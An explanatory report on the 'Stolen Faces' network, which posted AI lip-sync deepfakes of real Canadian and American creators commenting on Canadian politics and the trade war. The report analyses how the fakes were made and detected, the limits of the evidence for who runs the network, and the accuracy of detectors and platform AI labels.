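# How the Stolen Faces deepfake network impersonated real Canadian and American creators

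## The network, the report and the terms used

The Stolen Faces network is a group of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted altered videos of real online creators in the second half of 2026. Its operators took clips of creators talking to the camera, replaced their voices with AI ones and altered their mouth movements to match. This made the creators appear to comment on Canadian politics and the trade war between Canada and the United States. For example, the operators turned an American creator's video about dating as a Christian woman into a commentary on tariffs and job losses.

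Nearly everything public about the network comes from *Stolen Faces* (2026), a study by Steel, Aengus Bridgman, Esli Chan, David Hobson, Sequoia Kim, Mathieu Lavigne, Manon Paquet and Chris Ross. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a collaboration between McGill University in Montreal and the University of Toronto, issued the study on 12 November 2026. The Observatory has tracked how news and political content circulate in Canada since 2019, and during the 2025 federal election it published weekly assessments of bots, foreign interference and deepfakes. Canadian Heritage, a federal department, funds the wider research network through which the Observatory shares data with other groups. The Observatory has merged with another McGill body, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Our Work* page, and its reports come out under the Centre's name, so some news stories credit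 only the Centre.

The Observatory works without the platforms' permission. Its researchers collect publicly visible posts, captions, play counts and profile details. They do not have the login records and sign-up data kept by TikTok and Meta (which owns Instagram). Lacking this data hardly affects their ability to tell whether someone doctored a video, but it greatly limits their ability to tell who did it.

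### The size of the network

Steel and colleagues collected data for ninety days, from 7 August to 4 November 2026. In that time the 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram, posted 3,201 videos. The videos drew 22.1 million plays, 82% of them on TikTok.

That is an average of about 6,900 plays a video. The typical video probably drew fewer, since plays on both platforms tend to concentrate on a few hits. One invented story about an ultimatum from US President Donald Trump drew 5.1 million plays, 23% of the total. The 36 Instagram accounts averaged roughly 110,000 plays each, compared with about 70,000 for each TikTok account, but these figures aren't adjusted for the extra time that older accounts had to gather plays.

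The network's output rose from two videos a day at the start to 108 at the end, so the average of 36 a day, based on a total of 3,201 videos, is misleading. The network was still growing when the researchers stopped collecting data, and all the accounts were still active on 11 November, the day before publication. Steel and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a likely underestimate.

These totals count accounts, videos and plays, not the people whose faces the operators took, who include both Canadians and Americans. The number of people can't be inferred from the number of videos, because the operators reused clips. Steel and colleagues found one Instagram account with six videos, each with its own script, all made from a single clip of one creator.

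### The political calendar

The ninety days coincided with a trade dispute between Canada and the United States. *US-Canada trade war sees both sides dig in* (Dress and Hubacker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the United States declined to renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which will now phase out in 2036. Canada and the United States were in tense talks over tariffs when the network's first videos appeared on 7 August. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended negotiations on Friday 21 August, and at 12:01 a.m. the next day US tariffs of 50% took effect on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods, some 5% of Canada's exports to the United States. Canadian counter-tariffs began on 8 September and, according to Percival (2026) in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*, covered C$27.6 billion of American goods.

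Then came four votes in thirty days.

Quebec voted on 5 October. The Parti Québécois, which wants the province to become independent, won 59 seats to the Liberals' 40 and formed a minority government, according to CP24's *Leaders react as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026). The previous governing party lost all its seats.

Alberta held a referendum on 19 October. Voters chose between remaining in Canada and starting a process that would lead to a binding vote on separation, so even a separatist win would not have taken the province out of the country. An early count in ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) showed 76% for remaining. With 89% of votes counted, that share was about 75%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026).

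British Columbia followed on 24 October, two years ahead of schedule, after Premier David Eby of the New Democratic Party called a snap election. The provincial Conservatives won a majority and Eby resigned as party leader, as the Canadian Press reported in the Brandon Sun's *B.C. election latest* (2026). The US midterm elections came last, on 3 November, one day before the researchers stopped collecting data.

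By then the trade talks had picked up again. That week, Carney said "more intense" negotiations had followed a call with Trump, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More intense U.S. trade negotiations have started, Carney says* (2026). There was still no deal on 2 December, when Percival reported that Ottawa hoped for a preliminary one around the mid-December G20 summit in Miami.

The timing of the videos does not establish a motive. It would have suited anyone who wanted to stir up Canadian voters, but Canadians were already watching videos about tariffs and separatism, so an operator who cared only about views would have picked the same subjects in the same weeks.

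### Terms

A *deepfake* is video, image or sound that someone has altered or made with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Many of the network's videos are *lip-sync deepfakes*, which keep real footage of a person and redraw only the mouth and lower face to fit new speech. The original video is the *source clip*. In the dating example, the source clip is a TikTok that creator Ashley Hetherington posted on 17 June 2026.

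The *script* is the words that the altered speaker appears to say. The *synthetic voice* is the AI-generated speech that delivers them, whether or not it imitates the voice of the person on screen. A deepfake can therefore show a creator's real face with a different voice. The creator's followers may notice this at once, but people who haven't seen the creator before don't know what the real voice sounds like.

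A *fully generated avatar* is a speaker that AI has created entirely, without using footage of a real person. Such a video can mislead viewers just as badly, but it takes nobody's likeness. Researchers have no source clip to compare it with, so they have to look for other signs.

An *inauthentic account* is one that deceives people about who runs it or who is speaking. A person can run one by hand, and an automated account is not inauthentic unless it deceives people in this way. An inauthentic account can also post accurate information, as when a fake speaker gives a correct tariff rate.

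A *coordinated network* is a set of accounts whose shared material or behaviour points to common control or a common supplier. For example, fifty accounts might post near-identical videos because one person owns them all, or because their separate owners bought the videos from the same supplier.

An *AI label* is a notice that a platform puts on a post to tell viewers that it was made or altered with AI. *Plays* are the platform's count of times a video started. One person can start the same video several times, and someone who scrolls past after a second may still add to the total. The study's summary describes the videos as "seen 22.1 million times", but this figure counts plays. The number of people who saw them is unknown and must be smaller.

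Play counts also don't show where the viewers were. The closest available evidence is the follower data. Steel and colleagues found 16,055 TikTok followers with accounts registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States. These numbers are small compared with the about 18 million plays on TikTok, so most of the viewing probably came from people who didn't follow the accounts but saw the videos through TikTok's recommendation system.

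### Five claims that are easy to run together

*Attribution* is a judgement about who runs a network, and it may go no further than naming a place, an organisation or a state. There are at least five separate claims to establish between "this video is fake" and "a government is behind it", and the evidence can be overwhelming for one and almost absent for the next.

The best evidence that **someone altered the video** is the source clip. If the two videos match in the hair, eyes and hands but differ in the mouth and the words, the alteration is hard to dispute. This is true regardless of who posted the altered version, and it doesn't establish the poster's intent. A comedian might make a lip-sync deepfake and present it as a joke, and a fan might repost one in good faith.

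**The account is inauthentic.** This claim needs evidence of deception, which depends on both how the videos were made and how the account presents them. An account that shows a creator delivering a political script she never spoke, without indicating that it used AI, deceives viewers about who is speaking. Steel and colleagues found no disclosure of AI use on any of the network's videos. So for accounts with proven lip-sync deepfakes, little more evidence is needed to show that the account is inauthentic. More is needed where no source clip has been found.

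Showing that the accounts are coordinated requires evidence that they share features they were unlikely to arrive at independently. Proving that individual videos are fake is not enough, because unconnected people can use the same software. A shared typo is much stronger evidence than a shared topic such as tariffs, which many Canadians were discussing. Steel and colleagues traced the network through matching formats, titles, captions and typos. Even a strong match does not show whether the accounts have one owner or one supplier, and the researchers also have to rule out copying between accounts.

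Steel and colleagues judge that the network is "almost certainly" run from outside North America, based on the accounts' posting hours, countries of registration and language settings. They are far more cautious about naming a country, and describe the Chinese settings and registrations on some accounts as their only lead.

Account data can mislead because accounts can change hands. Fulde-Hardy's *#PuppetMaster*, an investigation by the network-analysis company Graphika, traced a set of Facebook accounts that had served Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation, to an account seller that mainly used the name Salva Store. Graphika placed the seller in Bangladesh with high confidence. Judging by the origin of those accounts alone would have put a Chinese operation in the wrong country. Likewise, an account registered in China may now belong to a buyer elsewhere.

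Steel and colleagues do not claim that a state is behind the network, and they write that they do not know what it is for. Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation*, also reported for CTV that the researchers could not determine who was behind it. Showing state involvement would take evidence of money, instructions or personnel. The network's location is not enough, because people run content businesses in every country, including those whose governments also run influence operations. Technology commentator Mohit Rajhans, quoted by Serapio, pointed out that people can make such videos "out of pure boredom". That is a fair warning about single deepfakes, but it is less convincing for an operation that was producing a hundred videos a day.

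The study supplies nearly all the evidence for the first four claims. Press coverage does little to confirm them, since Serapio's figures of some 3,000 videos and over 20 million views are the researchers' own totals, rounded. The article does include one piece of independent testimony, from Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old who posts about Alberta, Canadian and US politics. Bennett described followers sending in videos that paired Bennett's face with an AI voice and words that were not Bennett's. This supports the claim that people were altering creators' videos around the time of the referendum, but it doesn't show whether the accounts were connected or where their operators were.

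Some of the claims are also easier for an outsider to check than others. Steel and colleagues link to Hetherington's TikTok and show it beside the altered version, so a reader can compare the mouths in a minute or two. A reader would need the study's data to check that 293 accounts belong to the same network, or that their operators sleep when it is night in Asia.

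## Comparing the altered videos with the original footage

### The Hetherington reel

Ashley Hetherington's four-minute TikTok from June is about dating. On 25 October, an Instagram account called Raven, which Instagram labels as based in China, posted a reel in which she appears to discuss Canadian job losses, US tariffs and the Alberta referendum held six days earlier.

Raven's operator took the first 21 seconds of the TikTok, added an AI voice and redrew the mouth to match. The new script was far longer than the clip, so the operator played the clip alternately forward and backward for 200 seconds, or about nine and a half passes. If the clip had restarted from the beginning each time, Hetherington's head would have visibly jumped every 21 seconds.

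The operator probably looped a short stretch of footage because a clip without cuts or large movements is easier to alter and can be repeated to fit a script of any length. The original video was longer than the finished reel, so a shortage of footage doesn't explain the loop.

The side-by-side comparison by Steel and colleagues starts 92 seconds into the reel. If each pass lasts exactly 21 seconds, that is eight seconds into the fifth pass, when the footage is running forward again. Hetherington's head, hair and hands move identically in both videos, but the mouth and the voice differ.

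The blinks, nods and gestures in the two videos match frame for frame for 21 seconds. Nobody could repeat them that exactly, so both videos must come from the same recording. The TikTok is clearly the original, because Hetherington posted it four months before the reel appeared and the movements in the reel run backward in every other 21-second stretch.

### How a lip-sync deepfake is made

Lip-sync software has ordinary uses, such as dubbing films into other languages. *SyncAnyone* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that most systems hide the mouth and fill in a new one. Each step can leave traces.

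The software leaves everything outside the lower face as the camera recorded it, including head movements that went with the original words. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this mismatch between lips and head, and reports an average AUC of 97.4% across ten generators that were also in its training data. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detector did slightly worse on a generator that keeps the head nearly still, because there was less head movement to compare with the lips. Raven's reel should be fairly easy for this approach, at least in the backward passes, where the head moves in reverse while the mouth speaks forward.

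Next, the software masks the lower face, often with a large rectangle, because developers train these models by hiding the mouth in ordinary videos and having the model restore it from the soundtrack and the rest of the picture. The original video shows the correct mouth, so nobody has to label anything. Once the model is trained, a user can give it different audio and it draws a mouth to match.

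If the mask is small, the cheeks and jaw remain visible and still move with the original words, so the model may match the lips to them instead of the new audio. *From Inpainting to Editing* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "lip-shape leakage". A larger mask removes more of these cues, but it also hides shadows, hands passing in front of the face and the person's own features. The model then has to generate these details itself, and the face may look less like the real person.

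The third step is to **generate the mouth**. The model draws new lips, teeth and chin for every frame, using other frames of the same person as a guide. A single frame can look perfect, so researchers often check the motion for errors. In *LADDER*, Chen and Xu (2026) tracked 64 points around the lips in real videos and in the output of five generators. Three generators moved the mouth more than real speakers did, one about the same amount and one less. But all five produced motion that was too jerky for its size. The paper's measure of jerkiness, which compares abrupt changes in motion with the overall range of movement, was roughly 12% to 47% higher in the fakes.

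In *LoCC*, Datta, Jia and Lyu (2026) look for a related error. They trained a model on footage of real mouths to predict each frame from the frames before and after it. Its predictions are close for real videos but less accurate for lip-sync deepfakes.

Finally, the software **blends the new mouth in**. This can leave a faint seam, or skin that is smoother than the skin around it or lit differently. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists blending artifacts, errors at the edge of the face and mismatched lighting among the signs detectors use. The detector in *SAVe* (2026) has separate components for blending traces around the whole face, the lower face and the lips.

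Newer systems leave fewer visible seams. The systems from Zhang et al. and He et al. use a masking model only to make training examples, each pairing a real video with an altered copy. A second model learns to recover the real video from the altered copy and the original speech. Once trained, it can edit a complete video without masking anything, so a reel with no visible seam may still be fake.

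Better deepfake software is less of a problem for anyone who has the original clip, because even flawless artificial mouth movements have to differ from the original ones when the words are different.

### Measuring the match

Steel and colleagues also measured how closely the reel matches the TikTok by comparing pixel values across the 21 seconds. The median correlation was 0.90 for the hair, 0.84 for the eyes and 0.61 for the mouth.

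A pixel value is a number for the brightness or colour of one dot in the picture. Correlation measures whether the bright dots in one picture are in the same places as the bright dots in the other. The usual formula is Pearson's. If $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the original, $y_i$ is its brightness in the copy, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the two pictures, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

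The top of the fraction is large when the same pixels are brighter than average in both pictures. The bottom scales the result to between −1 and 1.

For example, four pixels might have brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40 in the original and 12, 19, 31 and 42 in a slightly degraded copy. The original values differ from their average of 25 by −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the copied values differ from theirs of 26 by −14, −7, 5 and 16. Multiplying each original difference by the matching copied one and adding the results gives 210 + 35 + 25 + 240 = 510. The bottom of the fraction is √500 × √526, or about 513, so the correlation is about 0.99.

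Now suppose the copy's values are 30, 10, 40 and 20, which are the original four in a different order. The products are −75, 75, 75 and −75, which add up to zero, so the correlation is 0.

Uniform changes in brightness and contrast don't affect the score. If someone doubled every original value and added 5, the copy's values would be 25, 45, 65 and 85, and it would still score exactly 1. A simple brightness filter therefore won't hide a match in a reposted video. But a score of 1 doesn't strictly prove that two pictures are identical.

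The median is the middle score, presumably from a list with one score per frame. A few bad frames hardly affect it, but it doesn't show how much the scores vary. The median could be 0.61 even if the mouths matched almost perfectly when both were closed and very badly when only one was open.

The mouth regions correlate even though the words differ, because both videos show the same person's lips in the same place and light, and lips are generally darker than the skin around them. Even two genuine frames of Hetherington saying different words would probably correlate well above zero. The gap between the mouth and the other regions is clearer when the scores are squared, which gives the share of the variation in one picture that a straight-line formula can predict from the other. That share is 81% for the hair, 71% for the eyes and only 37% for the mouth.

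### What else could lower the mouth score

Steel and colleagues' caption gives the three scores without a baseline. The most useful baseline would be the same 21 seconds after the same downloading, editing and uploading, but with nothing redrawn. The mouth's score of 0.61 would be strong evidence of alteration if the mouth in that version scored 0.82, but very weak evidence if it scored 0.65.

Recompression lowers the scores somewhat. TikTok compresses a video when the creator uploads it, the operator's software compresses it again on export, and Instagram compresses it a third time. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) studied this process on Facebook, YouTube and BlueSky, but not on TikTok or Instagram. They found that detectors trained on videos straight from the lab missed many more fakes once the videos had passed through a platform. Compression discards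 fine detail and tends to do the most damage where the picture changes quickly, which is often the mouth in a video of someone talking.

The eyes provide a partial check on the effect of compression. Like the mouth, they are small, detailed and moving, and they went through the same compression, yet they scored 0.84. Compression would have to degrade the mouth much more than the eyes to account for the whole difference in their scores. That seems unlikely, but it would be better to measure it.

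The effect of Instagram's processing on a video shouldn't be difficult to measure. Montibeller and colleagues need fewer than 50 uploaded videos per resolution to estimate how a platform compresses and resizes video, and they can then imitate the process on their own computer. If the same approach works for Instagram, it would show how an unaltered copy of Hetherington's clip scores after being uploaded there.

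Cropping and resizing cause a different problem because they move pixels, and the formula compares pixels by position. In finely textured areas, a shift of a single pixel can ruin the score. A row of pixels that reads 10, 40, 10, 40 becomes 40, 10, 40, 10, and the correlation falls from 1 to −1. The same shift affects smooth areas much less. A row that brightens steadily from 10 to 40 might now brighten from 20 to 50, which still scores 1. Hair is full of fine texture, so misaligned frames should have lowered its score sharply. It scored 0.90, so the frames must have been well aligned.

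A timing mismatch would mostly affect the mouth score. Lips open and close several times a second while hair barely moves, so an unaltered copy that was slightly out of sync could score well on hair and poorly on the mouth. This can easily happen when two videos have different frame rates. In one of Chen and Xu's test sets, all the real videos ran at 30 frames a second, but two of the five generators produced fakes at 25. Captions over the chin could also lower the mouth score of an unaltered video.

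These problems limit what the 0.61 figure can prove on its own. But they don't explain why Hetherington's mouth visibly forms different words, which is the main evidence that someone altered the video. The hair and eye scores are useful mainly because they confirm that the rest of the match is not just an impression.

If someone dubs a video by replacing only the soundtrack, the mouth in the picture stays the same and should score as it would in an honest repost. Comparing the video with the original footage therefore distinguishes a voice-over from a lip-sync deepfake. Detectors that check whether the lips match the sound have more trouble with this, and *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* notes that dubbing may affect them. Such a detector would flag an honest voice-over but may miss a good lip-sync deepfake.

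The other kind of dubbing redraws the lips to fit a translation. A creator might arrange this to reach viewers who speak another language, and the pixel scores would look just like those for Raven's reel, so the scores can't show whether the person agreed to the change. In Hetherington's case, the words rule out a translation, because the original is four minutes about dating and the altered version is a commentary on tariffs.

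### Six reels from one clip

Between 23 and 30 October, the account @anasxpongofurrov43 posted six Instagram reels made from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. Their scripts sometimes contradicted each other. Jikh's head, eyes and shoulders move the same way in all six, but his mouth moves differently each time.

The six reels would be strong evidence of alteration even if nobody had found the original, because all 15 possible pairs show the same head movements with different mouth movements. Jikh could not have recorded six scripts with every blink and head tilt falling on the same frame. Pairs of videos that differ only in lip motion would be ideal for training lip-sync software, but He et al. describe getting them from real footage as "virtually impossible" and had to make their own.

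So at least five of the six Jikh reels must be fake. Confirming whether the sixth is genuine would take the source clip or a statement from Jikh.

Comparing the reels with each other also reduces the uncertainty about compression, because the same account posted all six on the same platform and they probably went through similar processing. If they were reposts of one clip with only the voice-over changed, the mouths would match about as well as the heads.

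An analyst could use the same method on a single looped reel. Raven's reel shows every moment of Hetherington's clip nine or ten times. If each pass again lasts exactly 21 seconds, the frame at 5 seconds returns at 37 seconds, as the clip runs backward, and at 47 seconds, as it runs forward again. Her head is in the same position each time, but her mouth changes to match the script. Someone who had never heard of Hetherington could therefore show that the reel was fake without leaving Instagram. They would need to check the mouth as well as the head, because a loop with an ordinary voice-over would repeat both.

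### When no original turns up

The Hetherington and Jikh cases cover only seven of the network's thousands of videos, all from Instagram, although most of the accounts are on TikTok. Steel and colleagues write that Raven's reel is typical of how the network makes "many of its videos", but their summary doesn't give the number of videos they matched to a source clip. They report separate figures for videos built on real creators' footage, so they must have sorted the videos somehow. An analyst can often tell whether a video is built on real footage by looking at it, without finding the source clip.

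Finding the original footage can be hard. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 222 manipulated videos. The models had to search the web for related footage and explain what was false. The best model overall, GPT-5.5, fully explained 43% of the videos. It found 99% of the false points in videos where an editor had spliced in other footage to make an event look bigger or smaller, but only 11% in face swaps.

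The test doesn't include lip-sync deepfakes, and its cases are hard because Yu and colleagues kept only videos that had fooled two leading models. The models are also from June 2026 or earlier. But Yu and colleagues describe a problem that also applies to Raven's reel, which is that searching for a video's apparent subject may only turn up more of the same misinformation. Searching for tariffs and Alberta would not lead anyone to a TikTok about dating. A viewer would have to recognise Hetherington, or search using her face or the room behind her.

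If that fails and the video has no loop or sibling to compare it with, researchers have to rely on traces in the video itself. Compression makes these much less reliable. Chen and Xu retrained a standard image-based detector to spot lip-sync deepfakes, and its AUC fell from 0.93 on lightly compressed videos to 0.67 on heavily compressed ones. The AUC of their own detector, which uses only lip movement, fell from 0.92 to 0.74. *SAVe* reports an AUC of 0.66 when its detector was trained on heavily compressed video.

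Compression can also create false clues. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) describes how JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, whose edges can look like signs of forgery. The paper is about still images, but video compression also works in blocks, so an odd edge near someone's mouth may come from compression rather than a deepfake.

False alarms matter a great deal when researchers have thousands of videos to check. Chen and Xu set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, but it wrongly flagged between 21% and 35% in a different collection. Recalibrating it on 20 real videos from the new collection lowered the rate to 3.5% or less. Researchers studying this network might be able to recalibrate a detector with genuine posts by the same creators, as long as those posts had been through similar compression.

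A failed search does little to establish whether original footage existed, because the creator may have deleted the source clip or the speaker may be a fully generated avatar.

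## Automatic detectors of AI voices, scripts and video

The network posted 3,201 videos, and matching a video to its original footage is slow, so claims about the whole network depend on software that classifies voices and scripts automatically. The software classified the voice as synthetic in 94% of the videos and about 46% of the scripts as wholly machine-written, according to a summary of the results by Mon Carnet, a Quebec technology podcast, on 13 November 2026.

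Steel and colleagues are less specific in the study's own summary, where they write that the network uses AI voices and that its scripts are "often AI-written". They don't name the detectors there, or give their error rates or the number of videos tested. Without this information, the 94% figure is still fairly reliable, but the 46% figure could be well above or below the true share.

### How voice detectors work

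Developers train a voice detector on real and synthetic recordings until it can tell them apart. The detector often analyzes a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Voice generators can leave faint regular patterns in the spectrogram, and the pauses, breaths and changes of pitch in synthetic speech may be more even than a person's. The detector turns these signs into a score, and its user decides how high the score must be for a recording to count as synthetic.

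This kind of detection needs no recording of the person being imitated and no information about where the file came from. Resemble AI (2026), which sells voice detection, describes a cloned voice that its detector flagged with high confidence even though it had no watermark or other mark of origin. But the company chose this single success, so it doesn't show how often the detector is wrong.

Detectors tend to do worse on voices from generators that were not in their training data. Background music and compression, which often removes the highest frequencies, can hide the signs that detectors rely on. Detectors may also mistake a real voice for a synthetic one if the creator cleaned up the recording with noise-removal software.

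*Voice conversion* is harder to detect than ordinary synthetic speech, according to DuckDuckGoose, another detection company. A person speaks the words and software changes the voice, so the timing and breathing are human. The company discusses a romance-fraud ring in Taipei whose members allegedly built fake personas from insiders' voices. No public recordings of those voices existed, so investigators had nothing to compare the personas with.

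The Stolen Faces network's targets post videos of themselves talking, so an analyst could use speaker comparison software to check whether the voice in Raven's reel is Ashley Hetherington's. A mismatch would show that she didn't speak the words, but not that AI generated the voice, because a hired actor's voice wouldn't match either.

Hired actors are a realistic possibility. In April 2026, *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 inauthentic YouTube channels promoting Alberta's secession. Five used human narrators, including a voice actor in Pennsylvania, while others used what the researchers call "obvious AI voice-overs". The 6% of Stolen Faces videos that the detector didn't flag could have human narrators, synthetic voices that it missed, or hardly any speech.

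A synthetic voice isn't deceptive in itself. Many people have software read out their captions because they dislike their own voice or don't want to be recognised.

### How script detectors work

A script detector needs text, so someone has to transcribe the video first. Ross and colleagues transcribed 4,474 YouTube videos before using language models to classify the narration, and the Stolen Faces researchers presumably started with transcripts too. Transcription can introduce errors, and it replaces the writer's punctuation and layout, which might have helped show whether AI wrote the script.

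One way to detect AI writing is to measure how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text and estimates, at each point, how likely the next word was. If it gives the $n$ words in a text the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models favour likely words. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Four less predictable words, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, have a perplexity of about 14.

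Some people also write predictably. A routine news report about tariffs is full of stock phrases, and a detector that relied only on perplexity might misclassify it as AI writing. Many detectors are instead classifiers that developers train on examples of human and AI text, much as they train voice detectors. These can detect subtler habits of style, but they may miss text from a newer model or text that someone has rewritten.

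Short scripts are difficult for either method. At 150 words a minute, the script of Raven's 200-second reel would be about 500 words long, which gives a detector a fair amount of text to analyze, while the script of a 20-second video would be only 50 words long.

It is unclear whether a script translated by AI should count as machine-written. If an operator writes a script in one language and has AI translate it into English, the operator chose the claims but the AI chose the English words. A detector may label the script machine-written, which would be accurate for the English wording.

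The 46% figure covers only scripts classed as "wholly" AI-written, which suggests that the detector had a separate category for partly AI-written scripts, so people did not necessarily write the other 54%. Even a human-written script might be a news article or the transcript of someone else's video rather than the operator's own work.

Text from before AI writing tools were common gives a rough idea of how often such detectors raise false alarms, because little of it can be AI-written. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, describes an analysis of 8,885 long Facebook posts from 2018 to 2024. An AI detector flagged 5.34% of the posts from before 2023, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. A few people were already using AI writing tools such as Jasper, so some of these flags may be correct, but most are probably false alarms. This suggests that the detector's false-alarm rate on Facebook posts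 is up to about 5%. The rate could be quite different for transcripts of spoken commentary.

Ross and colleagues also found signs of scripted production that can be noticed without a text detector. One narrator referred to the "Atlanta prosperity project" instead of the Alberta one, and another read out the word "cough" instead of coughing. These errors suggest that the narrators didn't write the scripts, but a careless human writer could have caused them as easily as AI.

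### Correcting the measured share

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-written scripts that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other scripts that it leaves unflagged. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity misses 10% of AI-written scripts and wrongly flags 1% of other scripts.

The measured share includes both correct flags and false alarms. If the true share of AI-written scripts is $p$, then

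$$\text{measured share} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the rates above, a measured 46% becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.89, or about 51%. If AI wrote 506 of 1,000 scripts, the detector would correctly flag about 455 of them and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 494, for a total of 460, or 46%.

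The table shows the corrected share for several pairs of rates. The rates are invented.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if the detector flags 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 51% |
| 70% | 99% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 48% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 90% | 80% | 37% |

Many developers design their detectors to raise few false alarms, because a false accusation of using AI can do real harm. Such a detector would underestimate the share of AI-written scripts here, because it would miss more of them than it would wrongly flag. If the researchers' detector works this way, the true share is probably above 46%. But that depends on how it performs on these transcripts, and published error rates usually come from cleaner text.

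The formula gives a more reassuring result for the voices. The measured share always lies between the detector's false-alarm rate and its sensitivity. The detector flagged 94% of the videos, so it must have caught at least about 94% of the synthetic voices, unless it also flagged nearly every real one. If half the voices were human, even a detector that caught every synthetic voice would have to flag 88% of the human ones to reach 94%. The researchers would probably have noticed so many false alarms. It is safe to conclude that most of the videos have synthetic voices, although the exact share is uncertain.

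Sampling adds uncertainty if the researchers tested only some of the videos. With 300 randomly chosen scripts, a result of 46% would have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. The correction widens this margin because it divides the error by the fraction's denominator, which is less than 1. At 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the margin would be about 8 points, even if those two rates were known exactly. Repeated scripts widen it further, since a detector that misclassifies one script will probably misclassify its near-copies too.

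Genuine videos by the same creators could help to recalibrate a video detector, and would also show how often the voice detector raises false alarms. Genuine Canadian commentary on tariffs would be a better test of the script detector, because a video about dating uses different language. Estimating how often the script detector catches AI-written scripts would take more work, because someone would have to generate scripts with several AI models, turn them into speech, upload the videos and transcribe them again.

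### TikTok's AI label

TikTok runs its own checks for AI content and labels what it finds. In this network, it labelled only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, according to Steel and colleagues, but 92% of those with fully generated avatars, according to Mon Carnet.

These figures measure how often TikTok labelled two kinds of AI video, not how often it wrongly labels genuine videos. They also depend on the researchers having sorted the videos correctly. If one in 23 of the "real footage" videos actually showed an avatar, and TikTok labelled those at the usual 92% rate, they would account for the entire 4%, and the label might have caught no lip-sync deepfakes.

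TikTok (2025) says its video labels now show whether they come from the creator, TikTok's own AI tools or its AI detection.

The simplest way to label an AI video is for the person posting it to switch the label on. TikTok requires this for realistic content that is fully AI-generated or significantly edited with AI, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users*. Replacing someone's words and redrawing the mouth to match would surely count as significant editing. The label doesn't reduce a video's distribution if the video follows TikTok's other rules, according to a TikTok support page cited by GearBriefly (2026), a site for creators. Even so, the network's operators never disclosed their use of AI. They had an obvious reason not to, since their videos depend on viewers believing that a real person is speaking.

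TikTok can also read *provenance data*, a record inside the file of how someone made or edited it. The main standard is Content Credentials, which TikTok began using to label images and videos in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). If an AI video tool attaches these credentials, TikTok can label the video without examining the picture. Another Fortune (2024) article reported that TikTok also attaches these credentials to realistic content made with its own AI tools.

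Software can tell if someone has changed the video or its credentials, but this doesn't stop anyone from removing the credentials. A screen recording of an AI video is a new file without the original credentials, and many editing programs discard them on export. A video without credentials doesn't look suspicious, because most genuine videos have none.

That leaves TikTok's own detection, which doesn't need the poster's cooperation or any record in the file. In July 2026, less than a month before the network's first videos, TikTok announced a test of detection for accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics and other subjects (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*).

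The operators disclosed nothing, so all the labels on the network's videos must have come from TikTok's detection or from provenance data, including any that TikTok's own tools attached. This makes the 92% surprisingly high.

The European non-profit AI Forensics got a very different result a year earlier. Its report *Agentic AI Accounts* says it collected 43,798 posts from 354 TikTok accounts between 13 August and 13 September 2025. *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, also by AI Forensics, reports that most of the posts were AI-made, but that TikTok itself had labelled fewer than 1.38% of them. About 55% of the AI content had no label from anyone, so creators must have added most of the labels. If both percentages cover the same posts, TikTok labelled only about one in forty of the AI posts that creators hadn't labelled.

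TikTok's detection may have improved greatly in a year. The other likely explanation is that the network made its avatars with a tool that attaches Content Credentials, and the operators didn't remove them. In that case, the 92% would mostly reflect the choice of tool rather than TikTok's ability to recognise an AI-generated face. The wording of the labels indicates their source, so it could help settle this.

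### Why the label missed videos with real footage

Steel and colleagues think that using real footage "likely" keeps the videos from being flagged as AI, according to the Canadian Press account of the study in CityNews Toronto's *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026).

Most of the picture in the Hetherington reel is genuine, and the operators redrew only a small part of it. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that this is why TikTok missed such videos. A hypothetical detector might divide each frame into 100 patches, score each one from 0 to 1 for how artificial it looks, and average the scores. If artificial patches scored 0.9 and genuine ones 0.05, a fully generated frame would score 0.9. A frame with four redrawn patches around the mouth would score only 0.084, barely above the 0.05 of an untouched frame.

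If the detector used the highest patch score instead of the average, the redrawn mouth would stand out. But so would any odd-looking patch in a genuine video, such as one caused by a compression error or a beauty filter.

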